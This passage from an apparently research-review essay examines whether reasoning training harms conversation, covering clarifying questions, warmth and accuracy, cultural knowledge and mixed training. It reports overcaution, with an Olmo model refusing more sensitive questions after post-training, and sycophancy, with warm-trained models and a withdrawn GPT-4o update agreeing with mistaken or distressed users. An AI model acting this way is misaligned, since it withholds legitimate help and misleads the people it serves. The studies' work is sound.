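Fable 5.2 doesn't save tokens on every task, either. At its highest setting, it produced 275 million output tokens on nine demanding benchmarks, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Its first answer token took almost four minutes to appear. So a general push to use fewer tokens can't easily explain its short everyday answers. ifanr notes that Anthropic advertised clearer communication when it released the model but hasn't said which training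 change reduced the em dashes.

### Losing track over several turns

A clear, natural reply can still answer the wrong question. People often leave out something important at first and add it later, so a conversational model has to handle requests spread over several messages.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) used simulated conversations to test 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them either the full request at once or the details over several turns. Performance fell by 39% on average when the details came over several turns (one of the paper's captions gives 35%), and every leading model tested did significantly worse. Most of the loss came from inconsistency, and only a small part came from a decline in the models' best performance. Models that went wrong early tended not to recover.

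The drop was so widespread that it probably doesn't come from one company's training method. The comparison varies only the conversation, not the training, so it can't show whether training for reasoning made the problem better or worse.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to models misreading what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. A method based on this diagnosis significantly reduced the losses in a range of models. If this is right, the models can still do the task but misinterpret incomplete requests. That would resemble the complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what people want.

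### Training models to use corrections and ask questions

Two training studies from 2026 suggest that a good deal depends on whether a model practices in conversations or on isolated problems.

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, February 2026) turns mathematics problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher model. The student tries to solve a problem, and the teacher, which has the correct answer, comments on the attempt. They continue until the student solves it or runs out of turns. The student receives a single reward for the whole conversation, 1 if it solved the problem and 0 if it didn't.

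In this case, reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward on competition mathematics improved conversation, although critics blame this kind of training for poor conversation. Models became better at using corrections than models trained on single answers, and the skill carried over between mathematics and code in both directions. They also did better on requests whose details emerged gradually, making fewer premature attempts and asking for missing information more often, even though every training problem had been complete from the start.

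Reinforcement learning worked much better than imitating successful lessons. Cook and colleagues got the models to ask even more questions by adding a short stage of supervised fine-tuning first. In the examples for this stage, they sometimes replaced a wrong attempt with a useful question. The chance of a replacement was 0.75ᵗ on turn *t*, or 75% on the first turn, 56% on the second and 42% on the third. This trained the student on examples of asking early, before settling on an answer.

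The advantage over single-answer training is evidence of a shortfall, as defined earlier. Developers can get better conversation from the same sort of problem, but this doesn't show that ordinary mathematics training makes a model worse than it was before. Cook and colleagues suspect that it may, and cite earlier work suggesting that common forms of post-training reduce a model's ability to use feedback. Their training method also depends on a teacher that knows the answer, so someone unsure how to word a letter of condolence couldn't correct a model in that way.

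In November, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant lacked essential information. The seven models tested, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of such cases. Larger models were not clearly better. Zhang and colleagues blame training that consists mostly of single exchanges and rewards direct answers, which in effect penalizes models for asking questions.

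The habit can be dangerous as well as irritating. In one medical study, diagnostic accuracy fell from 94.9% to 34.5% when the description of the symptoms was incomplete.

The VagueBench benchmark is built by removing details from complete requests. In one example, the full request is to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, and the vaguest version is only "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request but reveals a missing detail only if the model asks about it. The benchmark measures whether the model asks, how many details it recovers per question, and how well its final answer matches the full request. It also includes the complete requests, so a model that always asks questions loses credit.

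If the bereaved daughter wrote only "Help me write to Dad's colleagues", a model that answered at once might mistake the letter's purpose and write, for example, an invitation to his retirement party. A model could instead ask what the letter should tell them and whether she wants to avoid anything. If she answered that he had died on Sunday and that she wanted under 200 words and no religion, two questions would have recovered three details, or 1.5 per question.

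To train this skill, Zhang and colleagues had a stronger model propose several questions at each point in a conversation. They scored each question by how many details it uncovered immediately and how good the final answer was likely to be, and subtracted a small amount for every extra turn. The model in training then learned to favor questions that scored above the average for that point. These scores give it much more information than a single reward at the end, because a single reward doesn't show which question helped.

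The trained model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, recovered missing information on more than 88% of vague requests and didn't ask needless questions about complete ones. It also improved on two outside tests not used in its training. Models can evidently learn to ask for missing information, and their usual failure to do so reflects what developers have rewarded more than a limit on their ability.

The study didn't measure models before and after reasoning training, so its explanation of why models rarely ask questions is plausible but unproven. The success rate also depends on a simulated user who answers every relevant question and never gets annoyed. A person buying a laptop will probably put up with three questions about budget and use, but someone who needs help writing a message on the day of a death may want a draft before any questions.

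## Warmth and accuracy

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter on the day her father dies wants kindness, but also needs the facts in the letter to be right. If a friendly tone and correct answers conflict, training that rewards correct answers could unintentionally make a model colder, which would help explain why the harm might be inherent to reasoning training. The two are logically compatible, because a model can say it is very sorry about her father and then point out that he retired in 2019, not 2018. But models learn from human writing, and people often soften or omit unwelcome facts to spare someone's feelings, so a model trained to sound kind might learn to do the same.

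### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o on warmer versions of real ChatGPT replies. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, reassurance and informal language, but the same content. To measure warmth, they calculated how much more probability a small language model assigned to each reply after words such as "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

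*Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Sycophancy here means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The models answered trivia and medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and prompts that invited them to promote conspiracy theories. Before the training they got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The training increased errors most when the user was sad or mistaken:

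| What the message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions, so it presumably describes the worse combinations of model and message. In one published example, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives another example, the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might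 call coughing "an interesting response".

The warm models hadn't become less capable in general. They solved school mathematics problems about as well as before, and only the smallest scored lower on a test of broad knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but after correcting for length, the increase in their error rate was still 7.0 points, compared with 7.4 before the correction.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). They tested two models this way in the 2025 version of the paper and three in the *Nature* version. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the researchers attribute the damage to the warmth rather than the fine-tuning.

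That is good evidence, but a cold model isn't a neutral control, because practice in being direct might offset some of the damage that fine-tuning does. The comparison is weaker still for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version, so it may have changed less.

### A reply with a neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and prepared three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, another made every reply warm, and the adaptive version matched the tone to the request: direct for facts and code, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medical and legal matters, and warm for personal troubles.

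They trained three models with eight billion parameters on each version and tested them on 11 datasets, covering mathematics, logic, code, facts, medicine, honesty, sycophancy, safety and empathy. They also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, but made only warm and adaptive versions of it. These are averages over the three models:

| Training | Facts (%) | Mathematics (%) | Honesty (%) | Empathy (1–5) |
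|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 3.66 |
| General chats, neutral | 59.3 | 54.7 | 46.3 | 3.16 |
| General chats, warm | 59.8 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 4.26 |
| General chats, adaptive | 59.9 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 3.28 |
| Examples like the tests, warm | 65.1 | 66.3 | 34.7 | 3.60 |
| Examples like the tests, adaptive | 63.8 | 67.7 | 51.7 | 3.61 |

The facts column combines the trivia, misconception and medical exam questions, which both studies used. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies to counseling questions.

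Neutral training lowered factual accuracy by about six points, as much as warm training did. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from imitating ChatGPT's conversations, regardless of their tone. This fits the earlier evidence that imitating another model's text can erase skills. Nearly all of the loss disappeared when the training examples resembled the tests.

The adaptive models still became less accurate on facts. After training on general chats, they lost as much accuracy as the others. After training on the closer examples, they lost about two points, slightly more than the models trained to be warm throughout. They did much better on honesty, which uniform warmth lowered by 15 points. However, the honesty test has only 125 questions, and one model's score on it doubled after neutral training.

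The adaptive models also hadn't become warmer. Their empathy ratings were slightly below the starting level after either kind of training, even though the questions came from people seeking emotional support. Shi and colleagues also built their own empathy measures, on which the adaptive version of Llama improved and the adaptive version of Qwen3 mostly got worse. A model that keeps its accuracy without becoming warmer isn't evidence that models can gain warmth without losing accuracy.

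### What the two studies leave open

Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, with twice the learning rate used for the earlier study's open models. That would cause more ordinary forgetting, which could hide a smaller loss of accuracy from warm training. Two of Shi and colleagues' three factual tests were also multiple-choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues found their effect in open-ended replies and little change on a multiple-choice test. The rewritten replies may also have been better than ChatGPT's originals, which would make warm training look less harmful.

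The reply weakens the claim that warm models do worse with emotional users. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 questions. The original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. After warm training on the closer examples, the drop was only four points. But they didn't give these questions to a neutrally trained model. They also didn't repeat the test where the earlier study found its largest effect, in which a sad user also states a false belief.

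Changing the tone without training also gave mixed results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that using a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to make models warmer raised errors less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues tried eight such prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama: four with increasing levels of warmth, one with the earlier study's instructions, and three that either limited warmth to where it was appropriate or put accuracy first.

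GPT-4o mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5% with the plainest prompt to 84.6% with the earlier study's prompt. The same change raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the more detailed prompt helped a weaker model organize its work, but it halved Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning. With a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics, GPT-4o mini scored 90.4% on mathematics. That prompt also included an instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth", and the model's replies to people seeking counseling were colder than with the plainest prompt.

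### Why the effect may not run in reverse

Both studies made models warmer and measured their accuracy. Neither trained a model on mathematics and measured its warmth, and the effect of warmth training on accuracy doesn't imply that mathematics training affects warmth. Two of the three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be colder performed about as well as the originals, although the training should have made them more accurate if coldness and accuracy simply went together.

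The warm models' errors were mostly failures to recall a fact or correct a person, and they could still do school mathematics. Typical RLVR problems don't involve an upset user with a mistaken belief, so the training gives a model no practice in contradicting people and no obvious incentive to become blunt.

Shi and colleagues also ran one small experiment with RL, rewarding Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly for empathy. The model's empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its mathematics score stayed at 87%, but its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. Training for empathy may therefore reduce factual accuracy and honesty even with RL, though a single run is weak evidence.

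A direct test would have people rate a model's replies to distressed users before and after RLVR training on mathematics, instead of giving the model a personality questionnaire.

### Compassion after training on code

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, June 2026) did measure a value after technical training. The researchers started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They gave one copy RL on coding requests and another RL on general helpfulness requests, then tested both on ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), which measures, among other things, whether a model acknowledges that animals can feel and tries to limit harm to them.

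Before RL, the model scored 60.2% on 30 matched English questions. After RL, the coding copy scored 30.3% and the helpfulness copy 15.4%, losses of about half and three quarters, which suggests that technical training is not especially bad for humane values. Supervised fine-tuning on code did no measurable harm (65.2%), while fine-tuning on helpfulness examples lowered the score to 35.7%.

With only 30 questions, the 15-point gap between the RL copies could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 points. The copies also learned from different reward models, which may explain some of the gap. Neither copy received RLVR, because a reward model scored the code without running it. On a broader test of moral reasoning in English, Malay and Hindi, the coding copy had no advantage (25.9% against 28.0%). All the results come from one small model and one LLM judge.

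Compassion for animals is also different from warmth toward a user. In one ANIMA question, a rancher is considering culling wild horses. The copy fine-tuned on helpfulness examples scored 0% and the copy fine-tuned on code scored 100%, though the rancher might have found both replies friendly. The first reply explained how to cull the horses and what it would cost. The second also presented culling as an option, but mentioned the ethical problem and more humane alternatives.

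### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

The best-known complaint about a colder model concerned GPT-5, and it followed OpenAI's effort to reduce flattery after withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". For GPT-5, the company wrote new tests for sycophancy and trained the model not to agree too much on examples that would normally lead it to. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to produce them. It describes GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emoji.

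When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman promised a warmer GPT-5, though Dupré reported in Futurism that he also called GPT-4o "annoying".

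OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone later that month. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would now use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. Tangermann was less trusting, and titled his article *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. Stock compliments also replace little of what the Reddit user had lost.

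OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the perceived coldness this caused. The 14.5% and 6% figures come from prompts designed to provoke flattery, so they don't measure the change in ordinary conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. But it also said GPT-5 should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend", so it apparently didn't intend the model to seem cold.

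Reasoning training might also have contributed, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than flattery. A long chain of thought is unlikely to have caused the tone of most replies, because GPT-5 sent most questions to a fast model and only the harder ones to a thinking model. The speed of the update suggests that OpenAI could make at least superficial changes to the tone without losing its gains in reasoning.

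Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, had evaluators compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 side by side. They only slightly preferred GPT-4o, a milder reaction than the protesters'. Surge AI described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional", and its evaluators thought both sounded too much like a self-help pamphlet.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI again considered the preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. These settings evidently didn't make GPT-5.2's prose easy to read.

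## Cultural knowledge and sensitivity

How much warmth suits a reader depends partly on where they live, and a model can't learn this from a warmth setting. If reasoning training makes a model forget local customs or stop applying what it knows about them, the model may confuse or offend people even when its tone is friendly.

### One birthday present

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) has a benchmark case in which a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the paper, the usual custom is to open it later.

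A model may recognize a custom but fail to act on it. Indonesian hosts, for example, usually wait to open gifts. A model could correctly answer a true-or-false question about this custom and pick "set the gift aside" over "open the gift right away" from a list, yet still get the schedule wrong when a woman in Jakarta asks for help planning her party and doesn't mention presents. To follow the custom, the model would have to leave out the half hour of unwrapping that an American schedule might include.

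Her American husband might then ask why nobody opens the presents. A good explanation could say that waiting avoids embarrassing a guest who brought a modest one, and that some families don't wait. A model could get everything else right and still stereotype by answering that "Indonesians are shy."

### Choosing an answer and giving one

Arif and colleagues tested three models on 9,261 situations like this one, covering 75 countries. The models either chose between two options or gave advice in their own words, and two LLM judges decided whether the advice fitted the custom. The table shows the percentage of answers that fitted.

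| Model | Two options, country named | Free answer, country named | Free answer, no country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6 | 58.2 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7 | 63.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3 | 74.5 | 51.9 |

They conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do in open-ended answers. This is a fair warning, but the gap doesn't prove that models know customs and fail to use them. Guessing between two options is right half the time, so a model that knew the custom in 51% of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 76% on multiple choice. The same calculation gives 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen, so guessing could explain most of the gap.

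Another of their experiments is better evidence of unused knowledge. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real custom, only 17.6% of Llama's free-form answers matched the real one. When the researchers blocked the false statement inside the model as it wrote its answers, about 58% matched, as many as with a prompt that didn't contain the statement. Llama still had the knowledge but deferred to the prompt, much as the models trained for warmth agreed with mistaken users.

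When the prompt named no country, the models' advice suited five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than the others. Naming the country cut this difference to between 7 and 9 points. The woman in Jakarta may therefore get advice for an American party unless she says where she lives.

*CultureForest* (2026) found a different weakness in larger models. Its 5,378 situations each involve three customs and together cover 53 countries and regions. Leading models scored above 90% when they chose one of four options, but none scored above about 53% when they had to judge each option separately and get all four right. In free-form answers, they broke a strict custom only about 0.5% of the time, by a trained classifier's estimate, but stayed neutral on it 29% to 47% of the time. At the birthday party, a neutral answer might advise thanking the guest warmly without saying when to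 open the present.

### The quality of explanations

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, asked ten models to judge whether behavior was acceptable and to explain why in a few sentences. GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 1, using a different set of situations for each quality:

| Quality | What a good explanation does | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Includes the main parts of the custom | 0.40–0.55 |
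| Specificity | Fits the person's own group, such as an ethnicity, religion or region | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Interprets a symbol correctly | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connects the person, the situation and the custom | 0.30–0.81 |

Specificity is the closest measure of whether a model avoids stereotypes, and no model did well on it. An explanation that described a real Indonesian national custom would still lose marks if it treated a Balinese Hindu and a Muslim from Aceh as interchangeable.

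GPT-5's scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.72 to 0.81). But about a quarter of their 78 strong disagreements came from confusing length with coherence, which could skew comparisons between a terse reasoning model and a wordy chat model. Vo and Koyejo didn't test models before and after reasoning training.

### Thinking on and off

Thinking before answering seems to help a model recall customs, at least on multiple-choice questions. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with and without thinking on CulturalBench, which has 1,696 questions about 45 regions, and on FORK, a small test about food customs.

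| Model | CulturalBench, thinking off | CulturalBench, thinking on | FORK, thinking off | FORK, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.76 | 70.85 | 74.64 | 73.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.50 | 78.24 | 74.46 | 73.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.76 | 81.26 | 78.26 | 81.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.60 | 89.16 | 72.83 | 78.80 |

All four models improved on CulturalBench. The two smaller ones scored slightly lower on FORK, but FORK has only 184 questions, so Qwen3-14B's 0.55-point drop amounts to one question.

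Each row compares the same weights with thinking on and off, so these gains come from thinking and could hide a loss from reasoning training. For example, suppose a model scored 85 before reasoning training, and afterwards scored 76 with thinking off and 80 with it on. Thinking would add four points, but the model would still score five points lower than before training.

Thinking doesn't always help, either. In *CultureForest*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with thinking on at all three levels of difficulty. When it had to judge each option separately, its average fell from 52.8% to 49.3%, but the share of questions it got right at least once in three attempts rose from 54.7% to 62.4%, so it was less consistent with thinking on.

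Other models in *CultureForest* gained modestly from thinking, but the differences between regions widened on the two easier levels. When Claude judged options separately, thinking again had the opposite effect, narrowing the gap between its best and worst regions from 48 points to 38.

### Reasoning in English about other places

Much of the available reasoning data is in English, and training on it can change the language a model answers in. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1.1, a family of Qwen chat models fine-tuned on 1,000 English examples of scientific and mathematical reasoning. Before this training, the models answered mathematics questions in the language of the question. Afterwards, they reasoned and answered mostly in English, even when the question was in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese. For someone who doesn't read English, this makes the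 model worse at conversation, even if its knowledge of customs is unchanged.

It is less clear that English reasoning makes the answers worse. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, though translating the question sometimes introduces errors they would otherwise probably avoid. For example, a model could translate the name of a ceremony too loosely and then give a well-reasoned answer about a different event.

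Forcing a model to reason in the user's language has mostly not helped. *MET* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B on moral questions in several languages, and the model's score fell by 2.17 points on average. *Crosslingual Reasoning* tested s1.1 this way on a broad exam. German results improved by about 3% in business but fell by nearly 5% in the humanities, while Bengali and Swahili results fell by around 6% on average.

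Asking models questions in the local language can move their answers further from local opinion. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models' answers with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The gap was larger by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the questions were in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than when they were in English. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected poorer cultural understanding or weaker command of those languages.

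Ye and colleagues got better results by training models to choose a language for each question. They first taught each model to reason in 30 languages, using translations of its own chains of thought. The model then answered cultural questions twice, reasoning once in English and once in a language associated with the culture, and they trained it on whichever version produced the better answer. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 78.24 to 81.58 on CulturalBench and from 73.91 to 76.81 on FORK. It recalled fewer cultural facts per chain of thought (2.8, down from 3.4), but 55% of them were accurate, up from 49%.

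This suggests that using a language can help a model recall the customs associated with it. But an LLM judge chose the better answers by comparing them with known customs, so the training also rewarded the model for getting customs right. Some of the gain might have appeared even if every chain of thought had been in English.

### A distilled model and its chat counterpart

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, suggest that reasoning training may have made one model forget cultural values. They told models to answer the World Values Survey as people from 18 countries and compared the replies with each country's most common answers:

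score = 100 × (1 − √Σ(aᵢ − rᵢ)² / largest possible distance)

Here aᵢ is the most common answer to question i and rᵢ is the model's answer. The researchers also gave the models short statements of each country's norms, which a model had drawn from a few of the survey's results.

| Model | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat version | 66.56 | 68.86 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled from R1 | 65.55 | 68.24 |
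| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 62.96 | 64.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from R1 | 64.13 | 65.60 |

Without norms, the distilled Qwen model scored about one point below the chat version. The gap narrowed to 0.62 points with norms. The distilled Llama model scored higher than the chat version both with and without norms.

Forgetting is a weak explanation for the Qwen gap, because the distilled model started from the base model, not the chat version. It may have lost something the base model had, but this comparison doesn't include the base model. The researchers also capped output at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of the distilled models' reasoning.

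One published answer shows how reasoning can lead a model away from public opinion. When asked to answer as an American whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbors, the distilled Qwen model considered empathy and compassion in its reasoning and said it wouldn't mind. Most Americans in the survey said they would. The model's answer was wrong as a prediction of the majority's, and the score counts it as poor cultural alignment. But a model with a perfect score would give every American the majority's opinion, which is also a kind of stereotype.

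### Before and after reasoning training

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether reasoning training harms cultural skill. Such a test would compare one chat model before and after RLVR on mathematics, keeping the language of its reasoning the same and testing it with thinking both on and off. People from each country would judge its open-ended answers. The existing before-and-after studies all change something besides the reasoning training, and their results conflict.

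*Crosslingual Reasoning* reports the most favorable result. The largest s1.1 model, which was trained from a chat model, scored higher than that chat model on FORK and on COPAL-ID, a test of everyday cause and effect in Indonesia. However, the chat model answered without long reasoning, so the gain could have come from either the training or the long reasoning itself. Letting s1.1 think for longer substantially lowered its FORK score.

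Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, found losses after training Swallow-8B to reason in Japanese. Swallow-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training on Japanese text, and it could already reason in English. Jinnai trained it first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL, mostly on mathematics, code and science.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Swallow-8B | After training to reason in Japanese |
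|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality in Japan | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Everyday morality in English-speaking countries, translated | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku (cultural bias) | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

Jinnai suspects that the model forgot some of its social judgment, and notes that it also got worse on the questions from English-speaking countries, so the loss wasn't specific to Japan. That is plausible, but the model also had to reason in a different language, which could have lowered the scores without any forgetting. RL also had odd side effects. On science, mathematics and code tests, 85% of the model's chains of thought began with the question of whether it was allowed to solve the problem.

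Zahraei and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model refused more sensitive questions as post-training went on. They asked it 29 questions, on subjects such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, after each stage. It refused 9.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after training on preferred answers and 35.7% after RLVR. The answers it did give were about as close to local opinion after RLVR (0.667 on the scale from 0 to 1) as just before it (0.670). Users would notice the refusals even if the model had forgotten nothing. But it isn't obvious why rewarding correct answers would teach a model to refuse, so something else in the RLVR stage may be responsible.

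*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that an earlier and smaller Olmo model agreed more with the World Values Survey after post-training, but less with two other sets of survey questions. Post-training can therefore seem to help or hurt depending on the survey.

If reasoning training does weaken cultural skill, a likely cause is that the training data contains little cultural content. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label cultural content in popular training datasets. They found it in 65% of the pretraining texts they sampled, 12% of instruction-tuning prompts and 18% of preference-training prompts, but only 0.76% of the prompts in a reasoning dataset. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

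These percentages show that reasoning data gives models little practice with culture, but they don't measure how much a model loses by training on it. After extra Japanese training, Swallow-8B scored 17.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B on Japanese morality. It lost only 1.6 of those points when Jinnai trained it further on mostly technical problems.

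## Whether one model can be trained for both

Training one model for both reasoning and conversation is the clearest way to test whether any loss in conversational ability is avoidable. Several research groups have tried this with small models, and developers of some larger models have described how they combine the two kinds of training.

### Prompts and rewards varied separately

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the reward, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes. Some copies were trained on competition mathematics, some on web questions from many subjects, and some on chat requests, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project. The reward came from either an answer checker or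 a reward model, which was never given the correct answers.

In the table, MATH500 and AIME test mathematics. AlpacaEval, here corrected for length, and Arena-Hard test open-ended replies. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
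| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

The model trained on mathematics with a checker still fell short on AlpacaEval, but it improved on the base model's score, from 4.3 to 29.9. Some of that rise seems to come from learning to end its responses. The base model ran into the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard requests, compared with 3.2% for the model trained on mathematics.

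Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did (79.2 against 79.8 on MATH500), although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Training with the checker had a small advantage on the harder AIME problems. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% of all answers, while format errors were rare throughout, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains.

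Both the prompts and the reward mattered for conversation. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems, and 12.7 points when they were web questions. Replies to competition problems can't vary much in how helpful or well judged they are, so training on those problems with a reward model improves conversation less.

However, a run with only 1,000 chat prompts scored 76.4 on MATH500, which suggests that these mathematics gains came mostly from abilities the base model already had. Commercial developers train models much more heavily for reasoning, and a conflict between the two skills might appear only with that much training.

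### What mixing costs

The copy trained on half mathematics and half chat, each with its own reward, was as good at mathematics as the copy trained only on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score of 46.5 was nearly 15 points below that of the copy trained only on chat, apparently because its training included mathematics.

But the mixed run was also trained on only half as much chat. When Yin and colleagues varied the amount of chat training, 1,000 prompts gave an AlpacaEval score of 34.8, 3,000 gave 46.4 and 5,000 gave 61.2. The 3,000-prompt run learned from about 31,000 chat replies, the same number as the mixed run, and scored within 0.1 points of it. The mathematics therefore seems to have replaced some of the chat training without undoing the effect of the rest. Having both skills would then require a larger training budget, which is close to what Altman said about GPT-5.2.

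That match could be partly luck, since each figure comes from a single run. Yin and colleagues repeated only the mixture that used the reward model for both halves. It scored 52.5 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval, both higher than the mixture that used a checker for the mathematics half. The checker may help a little with mathematics, but the differences in mathematics scores are about as large as those between repeated runs.

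Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, found a similar pattern with another base model, Qwen2.5-3B, and a different reward for open-ended requests. A program compares each reply with a good example answer. It checks the style, such as length and formatting, and looks for important words in the right order. For each key point in the example, the content score is:

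content score = key words that match in the same order / key words in the longer of the two lists

Suppose the key words in an example letter of condolence are "sorry", "father", "Sunday" and "funeral", and the reply contains "father", "sorry" and "funeral", in that order. At most two of the reply's words are in the same order as in the example, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Five open-ended tests |
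|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics problems | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 open-ended requests | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

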